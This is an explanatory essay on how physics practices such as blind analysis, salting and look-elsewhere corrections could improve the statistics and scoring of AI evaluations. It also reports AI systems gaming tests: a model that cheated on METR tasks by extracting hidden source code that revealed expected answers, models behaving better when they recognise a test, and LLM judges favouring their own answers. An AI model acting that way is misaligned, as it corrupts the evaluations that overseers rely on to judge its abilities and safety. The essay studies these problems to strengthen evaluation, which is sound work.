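# What AI evaluation can learn from blind analysis and look-elsewhere corrections in physics

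## What an AI evaluation measures and how chance enters it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, resemble an exam. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks, marks each answer and reports the share it got right. "Benchmark" is the usual name for a task set that many groups share. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and some also rely on them for safety decisions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes.

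An evaluation score is a measurement, and it can mislead. Miller (2024) argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations are experiments, and that the literature on them has largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments. In experimental physics, one of those sciences, researchers often fix every step of an analysis before they can see its result (blind analysis). They also discount a striking result if they looked in many places before finding it (the look-elsewhere correction), and agree beforehand how strong the evidence for a discovery has to be. Whether these practices would help people who test AI systems depends on what goes wrong in their tests.

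### One evaluation from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a programming test of 500 tasks. It is no longer a good measure of the best models, and OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, but it is unusually well documented. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a methods page from a research group that runs benchmarks independently, covers nearly every step. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report, and must change the code to fix the problem.

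People choose the tasks in an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers reviewed each problem, and they filtered out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. A stricter panel would have kept a different 500. Maintainers also revise task sets later. The team behind Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the computer's command line, removed tasks from version 4.0 that had become too easy to tell strong models apart. Removing those tasks lowers a strong model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

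The evaluator then builds a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and code through which a model takes the test. In its prompt, Epoch AI describes the problem, lists the tools, states a budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and warns the model not to edit the project's tests. The model works in a loop, taking one action at a time and seeing the outcome. It has no network access, and Epoch AI removes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the fix that a human eventually wrote. Another evaluator could reasonably make many of these choices differently, which can affect the scores. When Epoch AI overhauled its tools, environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, the models' scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* puts the effect of switching the scaffold, the software that runs the loop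 and supplies the tools, at up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

To run the model, the evaluator must also choose a company to host it, how much it may reason, and what to do when a request fails. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and an evaluator who counts an error as a wrong answer will report a lower score. Limits on computing resources such as memory also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits, keeping everything else the same. The model scored 6 percentage points higher in the most generous setup than in the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mostly stopped tasks from crashing. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it had failed before,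 for instance by installing large software libraries. Strict and generous limits reward somewhat different skills, so it is hard to call either one correct.

Here, a program scores the changed code by running the project's own tests, but people wrote those tests for other purposes. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. A second language model often marks open-ended answers, and the choice of that model can also change the score.

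Evaluators drop tasks that turn out to be unusable. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its computers and reports results on 484. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477, while Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 and later models on all 500. Epoch AI calculated that dropping the 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference is larger on other benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI initially recommended as a replacement, has 731 public tasks. OpenAI had 286 suspect tasks reviewed twice; the review that relied on AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and the one by human engineers 249. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed. Faults of that sort do little harm when evaluators are ranking models,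 but a good deal when they want to know whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

Finally, the evaluator reports a number, which may be an average over several attempts or the share of tasks the model solved at least once in several tries. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that this choice affects what the number measures.

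### Researcher degrees of freedom

These decisions are called researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices an analyst can make that change the reported result. Because the choices are defensible, an analyst can change the result without cheating.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much such choices can change a score. Twelve models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 harness setups, all of kinds used in published evaluations. The setups differed in the order of the answer options, the format of the prompt, and whether the score came from the answer the model wrote or from the option it gave the highest probability. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% under one setup and 89% under another. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one setup, but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places, and the other two won once each, by one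 question and by three. Test protocols usually fix the order of the options, but the scoring method mattered more.

Some tests are less sensitive to how they are set up. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores from repeated runs of the same setup varied by about as much.

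Analytic choices do the most harm when the analyst can see the score while making them. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low score looks for a bug and often finds one, but may accept a pleasingly high score without checking. The final score therefore tends to be too high, even though each fix is honest.

### Capability evaluations and safety evaluations

SWE-bench Verified is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. A clumsy prompt can hide an ability, so people who run capability evaluations work on elicitation, or getting the best performance a model can give. A safety evaluation measures whether a system behaves harmfully or whether its safeguards hold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly distinguishes capability evaluations from "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain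 way, and it treats attacks on safeguards as a separate category. These types overlap in practice. For example, a developer worried about cyberattacks may test a model's hacking skill, which is a capability, to make a safety decision.

Safety evaluations leave even more to judgment. The pipeline in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) starts with harmful requests from public test sets and gives the model altered versions of each one, for example with new wording or framing. It then places the request inside a simulated job, with invented documents, a conversation history and pressure to get the task done. Someone has to judge whether a reworded request is still the same request, and the researchers had human raters check this.

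The wording of prompts can even reverse a conclusion. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a measure of whether models know that they are being tested. Researchers look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates test-like prompts from others, then score the model by how well the pattern separates new prompts. In every model family studied, larger models scored higher or lower than smaller ones depending on the wording of the prompts. Two published studies disagree about the direction of the trend, and both results fall within the range that wording alone can produce. More test items would not resolve the disagreement, because the models' ranking changes with the prompts, but averaging over many prompts would help.

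Incentives also differ between the two kinds of test. A developer who advertises coding skill would like a high score, but one whose own policy requires costly safeguards above a certain level of ability would prefer a low score, and a half-hearted attempt to elicit the model's abilities is enough to produce one.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose that a model solves 350 of 500 tasks, a score of 70%. With 500 other tasks of the same kind it would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, Miller gives it as

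SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 66% to 74%, is the usual 95% confidence interval: ranges built this way contain the model's long-run score in about 95% of such tests. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

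The calculation treats the 500 tasks as a random draw from a much larger set. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar ones in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Someone who cares only about these 500 tasks faces less uncertainty, because only the variation between runs matters. Most people who quote a score want to make a broader claim, and for them the formula can understate the uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this kind of calculation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The formula can also understate uncertainty when questions are related. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one, because a model that misreads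 a passage tends to miss several questions at once.

A rival model scores 71% on the same 500 tasks, a one-point lead. To judge that lead, a statistician starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect, which here means that the models are equally good. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the null hypothesis is true. Chance typically moves each score by about 2 points, and the difference between them by about 2.9 (the square root of 2² + 2², before rounding). If the models were equally good, the rival would still lead by a point or more about 36% of the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that it is better.

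Physicists usually convert p-values into sigma, the equivalent number of standard deviations of a normal distribution (a bell curve). The one-point lead is a 0.35-sigma effect. Two sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 2.3%, and three sigma to about 0.13%. Five sigma, a common threshold for claiming a discovery in particle physics, corresponds to about 3 in 10 million. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (Cowan, 2013) cautions that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Calculating that probability also requires a judgment of how plausible the hypothesis was before the data came in.

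A test can produce a false positive, in which the analyst announces an effect that does not exist, or a false negative, in which the analyst misses a real one. Announcing an effect whenever p falls below 5% will produce a false positive in 5% of the cases where no effect exists. If the rival really were one point better, the same rule would miss the difference about nine times in ten with tests of this size. That hardly matters for a coding leaderboard, but a false negative is the more serious error when the null hypothesis is that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

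Comparing two overall percentages also discards information when both models took the same tasks. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't help distinguish the models. Suppose the rival solved 25 tasks that the first model failed, and the first model solved 20 that the rival failed. If the models are equally good, each of these 45 disagreements is like a coin toss, and 25 or more heads in 45 tosses comes up about 28% of the time. If the models instead disagreed on only five tasks, the chance of the rival winning all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The rival leads by one point in both cases, so only a task-by-task comparison shows that the evidence differs in strength.

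Miller therefore recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. The gain from pairing varies. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly at the 5% level with or without it. Published rankings often rest on weaker evidence. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, attributed 24 of the 25 gaps between adjacent entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard to noise.

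### Errors that more data does not shrink

A standard error covers only the error from random sampling. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to count how often a word appeared in a list of ten. It was right in 89.0% of 500 trials, with a conventional margin of error of 2.7 points. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, the figure was 96.6%. Fifty thousand more trials with the first wording would have measured its success rate very precisely without revealing that the order mattered. The effect of the order is a systematic error, which comes from the instrument or method and does not shrink with more data. The memory limits that Anthropic studied also cause systematic error, which adds to the 1 or 2 points that chance contributes.

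Averaging over many wordings or setups can reduce some systematic errors but not others. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the social science term "construct validity" for whether a measurement reflects what the researcher meant to ask about. An evaluator could run a flawless test of repairs to 12 Python projects and still learn little about programming in general. A model may also have seen the answers during training, or may behave better because it recognises a test.

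Physicists developed their practices for instruments that do not learn. Some of these practices guard against errors of choice, which arise when analysts can see the result while deciding how to obtain it. Others guard against errors of chance, including the luck that inflates the best result when many models or setups are compared. AI evaluators need to work out which practices guard against which errors, and which errors neither kind prevents.

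## How physicists hide results from themselves

Blind analysis spread through particle physics after about 1990. Its only purpose is to stop analysts from steering towards the answer they expect. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) explains the problem with the story of a horse.

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that could apparently add. When someone wrote two single-digit numbers on a blackboard, Hans pawed the ground until he reached the sum. He was usually right, even with his trainer out of the room. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a trial in which nobody present knew both numbers, and Hans failed. He had been reacting to small, unconscious movements by the people around him. According to *Blind Analyses*, a lecture to physicists (Oser, 2010), Pfungst later tried to suppress his own cues and couldn't.

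An electron cannot watch anyone's face, so in physics the bias can only come from the experimenter.

### Signs of bias in past measurements

Between 1930 and 1940 physicists published four measurements of the speed of light that agreed with one another, but all were about 17 kilometres per second too low, several times their stated errors. The physicist R. T. Birge, quoted by Klein and Roodman, later suspected that an investigator looks for errors until the result comes close to the accepted value, and then stops looking.

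Klein and Roodman also examined 83 measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. For each measurement, they divided its distance from a reference value by its stated uncertainty and squared the result. The sum of these squares, called chi-squared, should be about 83 if the measurements scatter around the reference as their uncertainties imply. Chi-squared was 131 when the reference was the average published before each measurement, and 250 when it was the 2004 average. Later averages should be nearer the truth, so unbiased measurements would tend to lie closer to them, but these measurements lay closer to the averages already published when they were made.

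That is suggestive, but Klein and Roodman do not call it proof. Physicists who share a technique also share its undiscovered flaws, which shift all their results together. The reviewers also chose which four quantities to examine. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, finds little evidence of bias in these histories, because the values tend to shift when a new technique arrives. Even the smaller total of 131 is well above 83, so some physicists must have underestimated their errors, as expected if their techniques had hidden flaws.

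Oser describes a case that comes closer to a controlled comparison. In 1981 William Fairbank's group reported that tiny niobium spheres carried one third of an electron's charge, which free matter is not supposed to have. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding a secret random number to each measured charge and subtracting it only after the analysis was complete. When the experimenters tried this on new data, the charges no longer clustered at thirds.

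### How an honest analyst gets a false result

A particle detector records "events", such as collisions or decays. Most are background, meaning ordinary processes that resemble the one physicists are looking for. Analysts remove background with cuts, rules such as "keep only events above this energy". Often a range of values for a cut would be equally sensible, but the number of events that survive in the region of interest varies slightly by chance from one value to the next. An analyst who can see that number may settle on a value that favours the hoped-for result.

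Klein and Roodman calculate how little tuning it takes. Start with 2,500 background events and apply ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of them. Honest cuts would leave 2,500 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 872 events. If the analyst has tuned each cut so that it keeps just 1% more events than it should, 963 survive. The apparent signal is the excess divided by the typical chance variation, which is the square root of the expected number:

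S = (1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.105 × 29.5 ≈ 3.1

Ten small biases have together produced a three-sigma effect where there was no real signal. Klein and Roodman add that an average bias of 1% is hard to achieve, since chance changes the number of events surviving the first cut by less than that. Oser presents a more realistic test, in which a simulated analyst worked through 1,000 data sets that contained only background. For each of ten cuts, the analyst chose the value between 0.88 and 0.92 that gave the strongest signal. The average signal rose from zero to 1.1 sigma, and the chance of a three-sigma result rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. Tuning on this scale usually exaggerates a result only mildly, but it makes a false three-sigma effect more than 20 times as likely.

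Searches for very rare processes can be biased more crudely, because the result may rest on a handful of events. Nearly every event looks odd in some way if examined closely enough, so a physicist can nearly always find a reason to drop an unwelcome one or keep a welcome one. Physicists can also discard whole periods of data this way. In the 1960s experimenters reported that the signal of a particle called the A2 was split into two peaks. They had been discarding runs in which the split did not appear, and the detector was complicated enough that they could always find a fault to justify doing so.

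Stopping bias arises when analysts keep looking for mistakes until the answer looks right. Klein and Roodman think it is probably the most common bias in their field. Albert Einstein and W. J. de Haas measured a property of magnetised iron in 1915 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, in agreement with the theoretical value of 1. The correct value is about 2. According to Oser, they knew about stray magnetic fields and other difficulties, but thought they had these under control once the result matched the theory. In the routine version described in Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, a physicist whose result disagrees with theory looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the disagreement is gone. An AI evaluator who investigates only disappointing scores introduces the same bias.

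Physicists try to prevent an analyst's hopes from biasing a result, instead of correcting for the bias afterward, because nobody can estimate how large it is. By contrast, they can usually estimate the effect of a faulty instrument and include it in the stated uncertainty.

### Hiding a number

Frank Dunnington published one of the earliest blind measurements in physics in 1932. He wanted to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his formula included the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle close to 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact figure. He could still inspect all his data, make corrections and estimate errors without knowing the angle. He measured it and calculated the ratio only after he had finished that work.

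Withholding the exact value of one quantity suits a small experiment in which that quantity enters the calculation at the last step. In the 1980s, a group in Irvine, California, tested the law of gravity with a 43-gram weight whose mass the group knew only to within 1%. Someone outside the group kept the exact figure.

Larger experiments usually need precise detector settings for calibration long before the analysis ends, so physicists hide the answer in software instead. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, measured a quantity called ε′/ε, which describes a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of particles called kaons. Two earlier experiments disagreed about its value. KTeV's analysis program displayed

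ε′/ε (hidden) = ±1 × ε′/ε + C

where the computer had chosen both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. Suppose that the true value is 20 (in ten-thousandths), C is −35 and the sign is negative. The program displays −55. If the analysts then make a correction that raises the true value to 22, the display falls to −57. They can see how much the correction matters but not whether it brings the answer closer to the one they expect.

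Physicists can still see everything except the answer, including the data, the simulations and the size of the uncertainty. The method works best for a precise measurement of a single quantity, provided the answer isn't simply a count of events. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to evaluate its systematic errors fully, but it kept C hidden until a week before it announced the result.

A graph can reveal a result even when the analysis program keeps it hidden. The BaBar experiment in California was looking for a difference between the decay times of particles called B mesons and those of their antiparticles, and anyone who plotted the two sets of times could see it. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) explains that BaBar hid the difference by plotting one set in mirror image and shifting both by a secret amount. The physicists later found that they could simply combine the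 two sets in one graph, which cancelled out the difference but still let them check whether their model fitted the data.

### Separate teams and a secret clock

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron. In a magnetic field, its spin axis turns like a wobbling top's, and physicists calculate the muon's magnetic strength, g, from the rate of turning. The experiments are called "muon g-2" because they measure how far g is from 2.

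Calculating g requires two frequencies, one for the muon's motion and one for the strength of the magnetic field. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, one group measured the muon frequency and another the field frequency, and each added its own secret offset. The groups could discuss their work freely, but neither could calculate g until they combined their results. This method, which Klein and Roodman call a divided analysis, suits measurements that split naturally into independent parts.

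A later muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab added more layers of blinding. According to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*, two scientists from outside the collaboration set the experiment's main clock in March 2018 and told nobody the setting. The clock nominally ran at 40 megahertz, but its true rate was between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*). Every measured muon frequency was therefore off by an unknown amount. The range of possible settings was about 400 times as wide as the final uncertainty, far too wide for anyone to work backwards from an expected answer.

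Five teams then analysed the muon data separately, each with its own software offset. As Khechadoorian describes in *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*, each analyst picked a string of text, which a program converted into the offset. The separate offsets hid each team's result from the other teams as well as from itself, so no team could stop checking just because its result matched another's. After each team had finished and reviewers had examined its work, the teams switched to a common offset, still secret, and compared results.

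*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average. Fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion, which is small compared with the statistical uncertainty of 114 parts per billion. The collaboration learned the true clock setting only after it had completed and frozen every part of the measurement.

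The 2025 result also came with corrections to the experiment's two earlier results, which had been blind too. The physicists had underestimated the effects of small changes in the detectors' response and of brief magnetic disturbances, and one correction had the wrong sign. Fixing these errors moved the earlier results by 50 and 98 parts per billion. Blinding had not prevented the mistakes, but the collaboration settled the fixes before it unblinded the new data, so nobody could choose them to make the old and new results agree.

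### Hiding part of the data

The modern use of blind analysis in particle physics began around 1990 with E791, a Brookhaven experiment that looked for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron. Established theory did not allow this decay, so even one or two events would have been startling. The experimenters knew what mass and sideways momentum such an event would have, so they drew a box around those values and let nobody look inside. They chose all their cuts using events outside the box, predicted how much background to expect inside, and then opened it. The box was empty, so they reported an upper limit on how often the decay can happen.

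This method, the hidden signal box, is now standard in searches for rare decays. Analysts have to know in advance where the signal would appear and be able to estimate the background without looking there. They usually make the hidden box larger than the region they intend to use, because they can shrink it later without having seen its contents.

The search for the Higgs boson met those conditions in 2012. Data from the previous year had shown signs of a new particle with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, researchers hid that mass range in the new data, tested their model on the rest, and then looked at the hidden range and found the particle.

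Physicists who search for an unknown particle often do not know its mass, so they do not know where to draw a box around the signal. They can instead develop the analysis on a small, random part of the data and apply it unchanged to the rest. A cut that favoured the signal by chance in the small part should not favour it in the rest. An early search for gravitational waves tuned its analysis on 10% of the data and then discarded that part. Oser describes a team that thought it had discovered a particle in collisions of heavy ions. The team later split a new data set in this way, compared the two parts, and found that the claim did not hold up.

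Dividing the data prevents analysts from tuning their cuts to chance fluctuations, but they can still see a partial result. The open part also has to be representative. If the detector behaved differently at night, a daytime sample would be misleading. Klein and Roodman advise leaving the open part out of the final result if it exceeds about 30% of the data.

### Adding and removing events

Physicists cannot hide a count of events with an offset, but they can mix extra events into the data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada measured the flow of solar neutrinos, which are nearly undetectable particles, by counting the neutrons they knocked loose in a tank of heavy water. Cosmic rays also knock neutrons loose, so the physicists normally excluded all data from the 20 seconds after one passed. For the blind analysis, a secret exception to that rule let in an unknown number of these neutrons,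 which looked almost exactly like those knocked loose by solar neutrinos.

Adding events is not quite enough on its own, because the analysts would know that the true count was lower than the one they saw. If the count looked low, they might search for missing events but not for extra background. The observatory therefore also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%, so that the analysts could not infer the true count from the one they saw. When they restored the data, the result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, in good agreement with the 5.09 million they had measured before. Blinding makes this agreement more convincing, because the analysts could not have aimed for it.

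Some experiments that search for dark matter, the unseen matter thought to make up most of the mass in the universe, use a version of this called salting. LUX, a tank of liquid xenon about a mile underground in South Dakota, looked for the faint flashes that dark matter particles might cause. Its researchers decided against a hidden box because stray particles and detector faults can produce strange events in the region a box would cover, and they needed to see those events to understand them. According to *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies (2019)*, they took pulses from a calibration with tritium and recombined them to look like dark matter. They added roughly 100 of these fake events to the data and kept the list in a restricted database. Analysts could examine every event, but the keeper of the list didn't tell them which were fake until they had finished.

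CDMSlite, another dark matter search, replaced some real events with fake ones. The analysts knew only that the number of fakes was between 280 and 840. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit (2018)* reports that there were 393, of which 105 survived the cuts alongside 401 real events. The analysts also had less reason to tailor their cuts to the events they could see, because they knew that unseen real events would return after unblinding.

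Salting suits searches in which analysts must study the signal region itself, but it works only if the fake events are convincing, because analysts can ignore any they recognise.

The most elaborate test of this kind came in September 2010, when a small group within LIGO, the US gravitational-wave observatory, and its European partner Virgo secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing gravitational wave. Members of the two collaborations knew that such a "blind injection" might happen, but not when or whether one had. They found the signal, analysed it for months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was fake. Unlike the salt at LUX, the injection went through the instrument itself, so it tested the detectors and the software as well as the collaborations' review. The test took a great deal of time, but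 it showed that LIGO could detect a real signal, which it first did in 2015.

### Who unblinds, and what may change afterwards

Analysts shouldn't decide on their own when to look at the result. At BaBar, they presented their work while the result was still hidden, and could unblind it only after satisfying a wider analysis group or an internal review committee. Because the reviewers couldn't see the result, they had to judge the method. The muon g-2 collaboration at Fermilab required unanimous agreement to unblind. Its members gathered in Liverpool in July 2023 to unblind an earlier round of data, and Wright, in *Mismatch with Standard-Model Predictions Reaches 5 Sigma*, describes them entering numbers from two sealed envelopes into a computer.

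An unblinded result may be obviously wrong, for example because the analysts forgot a source of background, or left out a correction and got something physically impossible. Oser agrees with Klein and Roodman that nobody has to publish a result known to be false. Oser's rule is that analysts should disclose the whole procedure, including the blind answer and why they doubt it, and state that the corrected answer is no longer blind. Oser also recommends writing down before unblinding which checks will follow and what the analysts will do about each outcome.

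The rules are stricter for a hidden box. If it turns out to contain events that are plainly background and that an omitted cut would have removed, Klein and Roodman let analysts either keep the events and report a weaker limit, or apply the missing cut and work out how the late change affects the statistics. They do not let analysts adjust a cut to remove or rescue a particular event.

LUX faced a case like this in 2016, when the team removed the salt and noticed two small groups of events whose light pulses could not have come from the liquid xenon (*Dark Matter Searches with LUX (2017)*). It added two cuts to exclude them. Dropping events at that stage can make a search look more sensitive than it was. To limit this risk, the team designed the cuts using only calibration data and reported when it had added them in *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib,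 Alsum and colleagues, 2016).

### Objections and replies

Oser reports seeing more acrimony over blinding than over almost any other topic in physics. Some complain that it slows the work down, and researchers on a salted experiment also spend time studying fake events. Oser replies that much of the delay is intended. He advises analysts to list every check they would make if the answer came out absurd, and to make them all before they look at the result. Some physicists ask how they will know that a blind answer is right. Oser thinks this question usually settles the argument in favour of blinding, because anyone who asks it has been judging results by whether they match the expected answer.

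Blinding may still be needed when several teams analyse the data independently or when the data are public, though some say that either would be enough to guard against bias. Independent teams are good at finding errors, but the second team may stop checking once its result matches the first team's. Outsiders who reanalyse public data may share the original team's expectations.

The risk of missing a surprise is more serious. Klein and Roodman repeat a story from the physicist Burton Richter, whose team was looking for a rare decay of a particle called the pion. An earlier experiment had suggested that fewer than one pion in a million decays this way, so the team concentrated on reducing background. Then it heard that physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, had seen the decay about 100 times as often. When Richter's team looked properly, the signal was obvious and had been there from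 the first day. A hidden box could have concealed such a signal for years. Klein and Roodman reply that the team would have seen it by exploring a small open sample. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) go further, arguing that blinding exposes investigators to unexpected patterns, which make them look harder at their theory and methods. That seems plausible for salting and hidden offsets, where analysts still see all the data, but less so for a hidden box.

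Golub adds that blinding can severely hamper the search for systematic errors, and cites KTeV's early removal of the hidden sign as an example. Physicists often find a fault in their instrument by noticing that the answer changes when it should not. Oser replies that a well-designed scheme hides only the final answer. KTeV's experience supports both of them to some extent. Full blinding did hinder the work, but the physicists solved the problem by revealing the sign early and keeping the rest hidden.

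Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that traditional blinding does not work for many searches at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists there look for small bumps in enormous data sets. Theory predicts the background to within a few per cent, but the data are precise to a few tenths of a per cent, so analysts who unblind the data should expect departures from the prediction that have nothing to do with a new particle. They then have to investigate these departures with the data in full view, and the analysis is no longer blind. For these searches, Chekanov proposes that analysts look at the data from the start but use standard selection rules written by groups not involved in the search. This is not blinding in the usual sense, but it still takes many of the choices away from the people who want a discovery.

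Chekanov also observes that traditional blinding has produced no unexpected discovery beyond established theory in recent decades. This is weaker evidence against blinding than it sounds, because several of the unblinded successes Chekanov lists, including the W boson and the top quark, were particles that theorists had predicted. Nobody knows how many false discoveries blinding has prevented, either, since physicists rarely publish those cases.

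Blinding removes only the influence of the analyst's expectations. OPERA's 2011 finding that neutrinos travel faster than light came from a blind analysis and was still wrong. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method can work where people identify signals or reject background by inspecting events one at a time. Each decision directly changes the count, and the person making it knows in which direction. Many AI evaluations rely on people to judge answers one by one, so evaluators would have to hide something else from them, such as which model wrote the answer.

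## Hiding results from the people who score AI systems

After a model finishes a test, people have to decide which crashed attempts to repeat, which tasks were unfair, whether an odd answer counts, and what to do if the model cheated. One such decision made a large difference when METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published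 all three figures and considers none of them robust.

Because METR already had a rule, it did not have to choose a headline figure after seeing all three. But someone still has to judge whether a particular attempt was cheating, and a reviewer who knows the model's name and its running score also knows what each verdict will do to the result. Evaluators could hide both. Most of the physicists' methods have a counterpart at some step of an AI evaluation:

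| Step in the evaluation | What to hide | Closest method in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the harness | The tasks that will count | Tuning on a small open sample |
| Judging answers, crashes and cheating | Model names and running totals | Withholding one number until the end |
| Choosing exclusions and statistics | Which model produced which result | Secret offset or sign |
| Checking the answer key | Whether the model's answer passed | Adding and removing events |
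| Testing the reviewers | Which cases the organisers planted | Salting |

### Masking which model leads

A secret offset protects a benchmark score poorly, because anyone who has the list of passes and failures can count the passes. An offset is more useful for a figure that requires a longer calculation, such as a time horizon. A program could multiply every estimate by a secret factor, so that analysts who fixed a bug would see the estimate rise by a fifth without learning whether it had crossed a safety threshold. The task-by-task results would have to stay hidden from the analysts, or they could redo the calculation.

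Shuffling works better for counts. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) describes its use in psychology. A data manager shuffles the measured outcomes, which removes any effect but leaves the rest of the data intact. An analyst develops the whole analysis on the shuffled data and registers it before receiving the real data.

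If two models have attempted the same tasks, the data manager can toss a coin for each task to decide which model's result to call A and which B. In the earlier example, where two models disagreed on 45 of 500 tasks, the analyst can still see that there were 45 disagreements, but A's share of them now depends only on the coin tosses. The analyst can drop broken tasks, choose a formula and test the code without knowing which model benefits. If each model tried each task several times, the manager gives all of a model's attempts at a task the same label so that the analyst can see how much they vary.

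The psychologists Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen recommend the method because of their experience in a project that repeated published studies. The original authors raised reasonable concerns about data quality and coding errors, but many came only after they had seen whether their findings held up. By then neither side could consider the concerns objectively. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen propose showing the original authors the shuffled data and the finished analysis before revealing the results. An AI developer who thinks an outside evaluator used a poor harness could object at the same stage, and the objection would be more credible than one made after a disappointing score.

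### Whether hiding names is enough

When a language model scores open-ended answers, the author named on an answer can affect its score. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. Claude scored its own work 28 points lower when the label attributed it to Gemini. The labels shifted overall judgments of which text was best more than they shifted detailed scores for qualities such as coherence.

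*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) used a task designed to remove stylistic clues about the source of the work. Most often, a judge raised its scores for work labelled as its own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, regardless of the true source.

Hiding names would prevent this, but it would do little to stop model judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight model judges ranked answers to the same 200 medical questions with and without the names of the models that had written them. Without names, the judges favoured their own answers by about 1.24 places in the ranking. Adding the names reduced that figure by 0.09 places.

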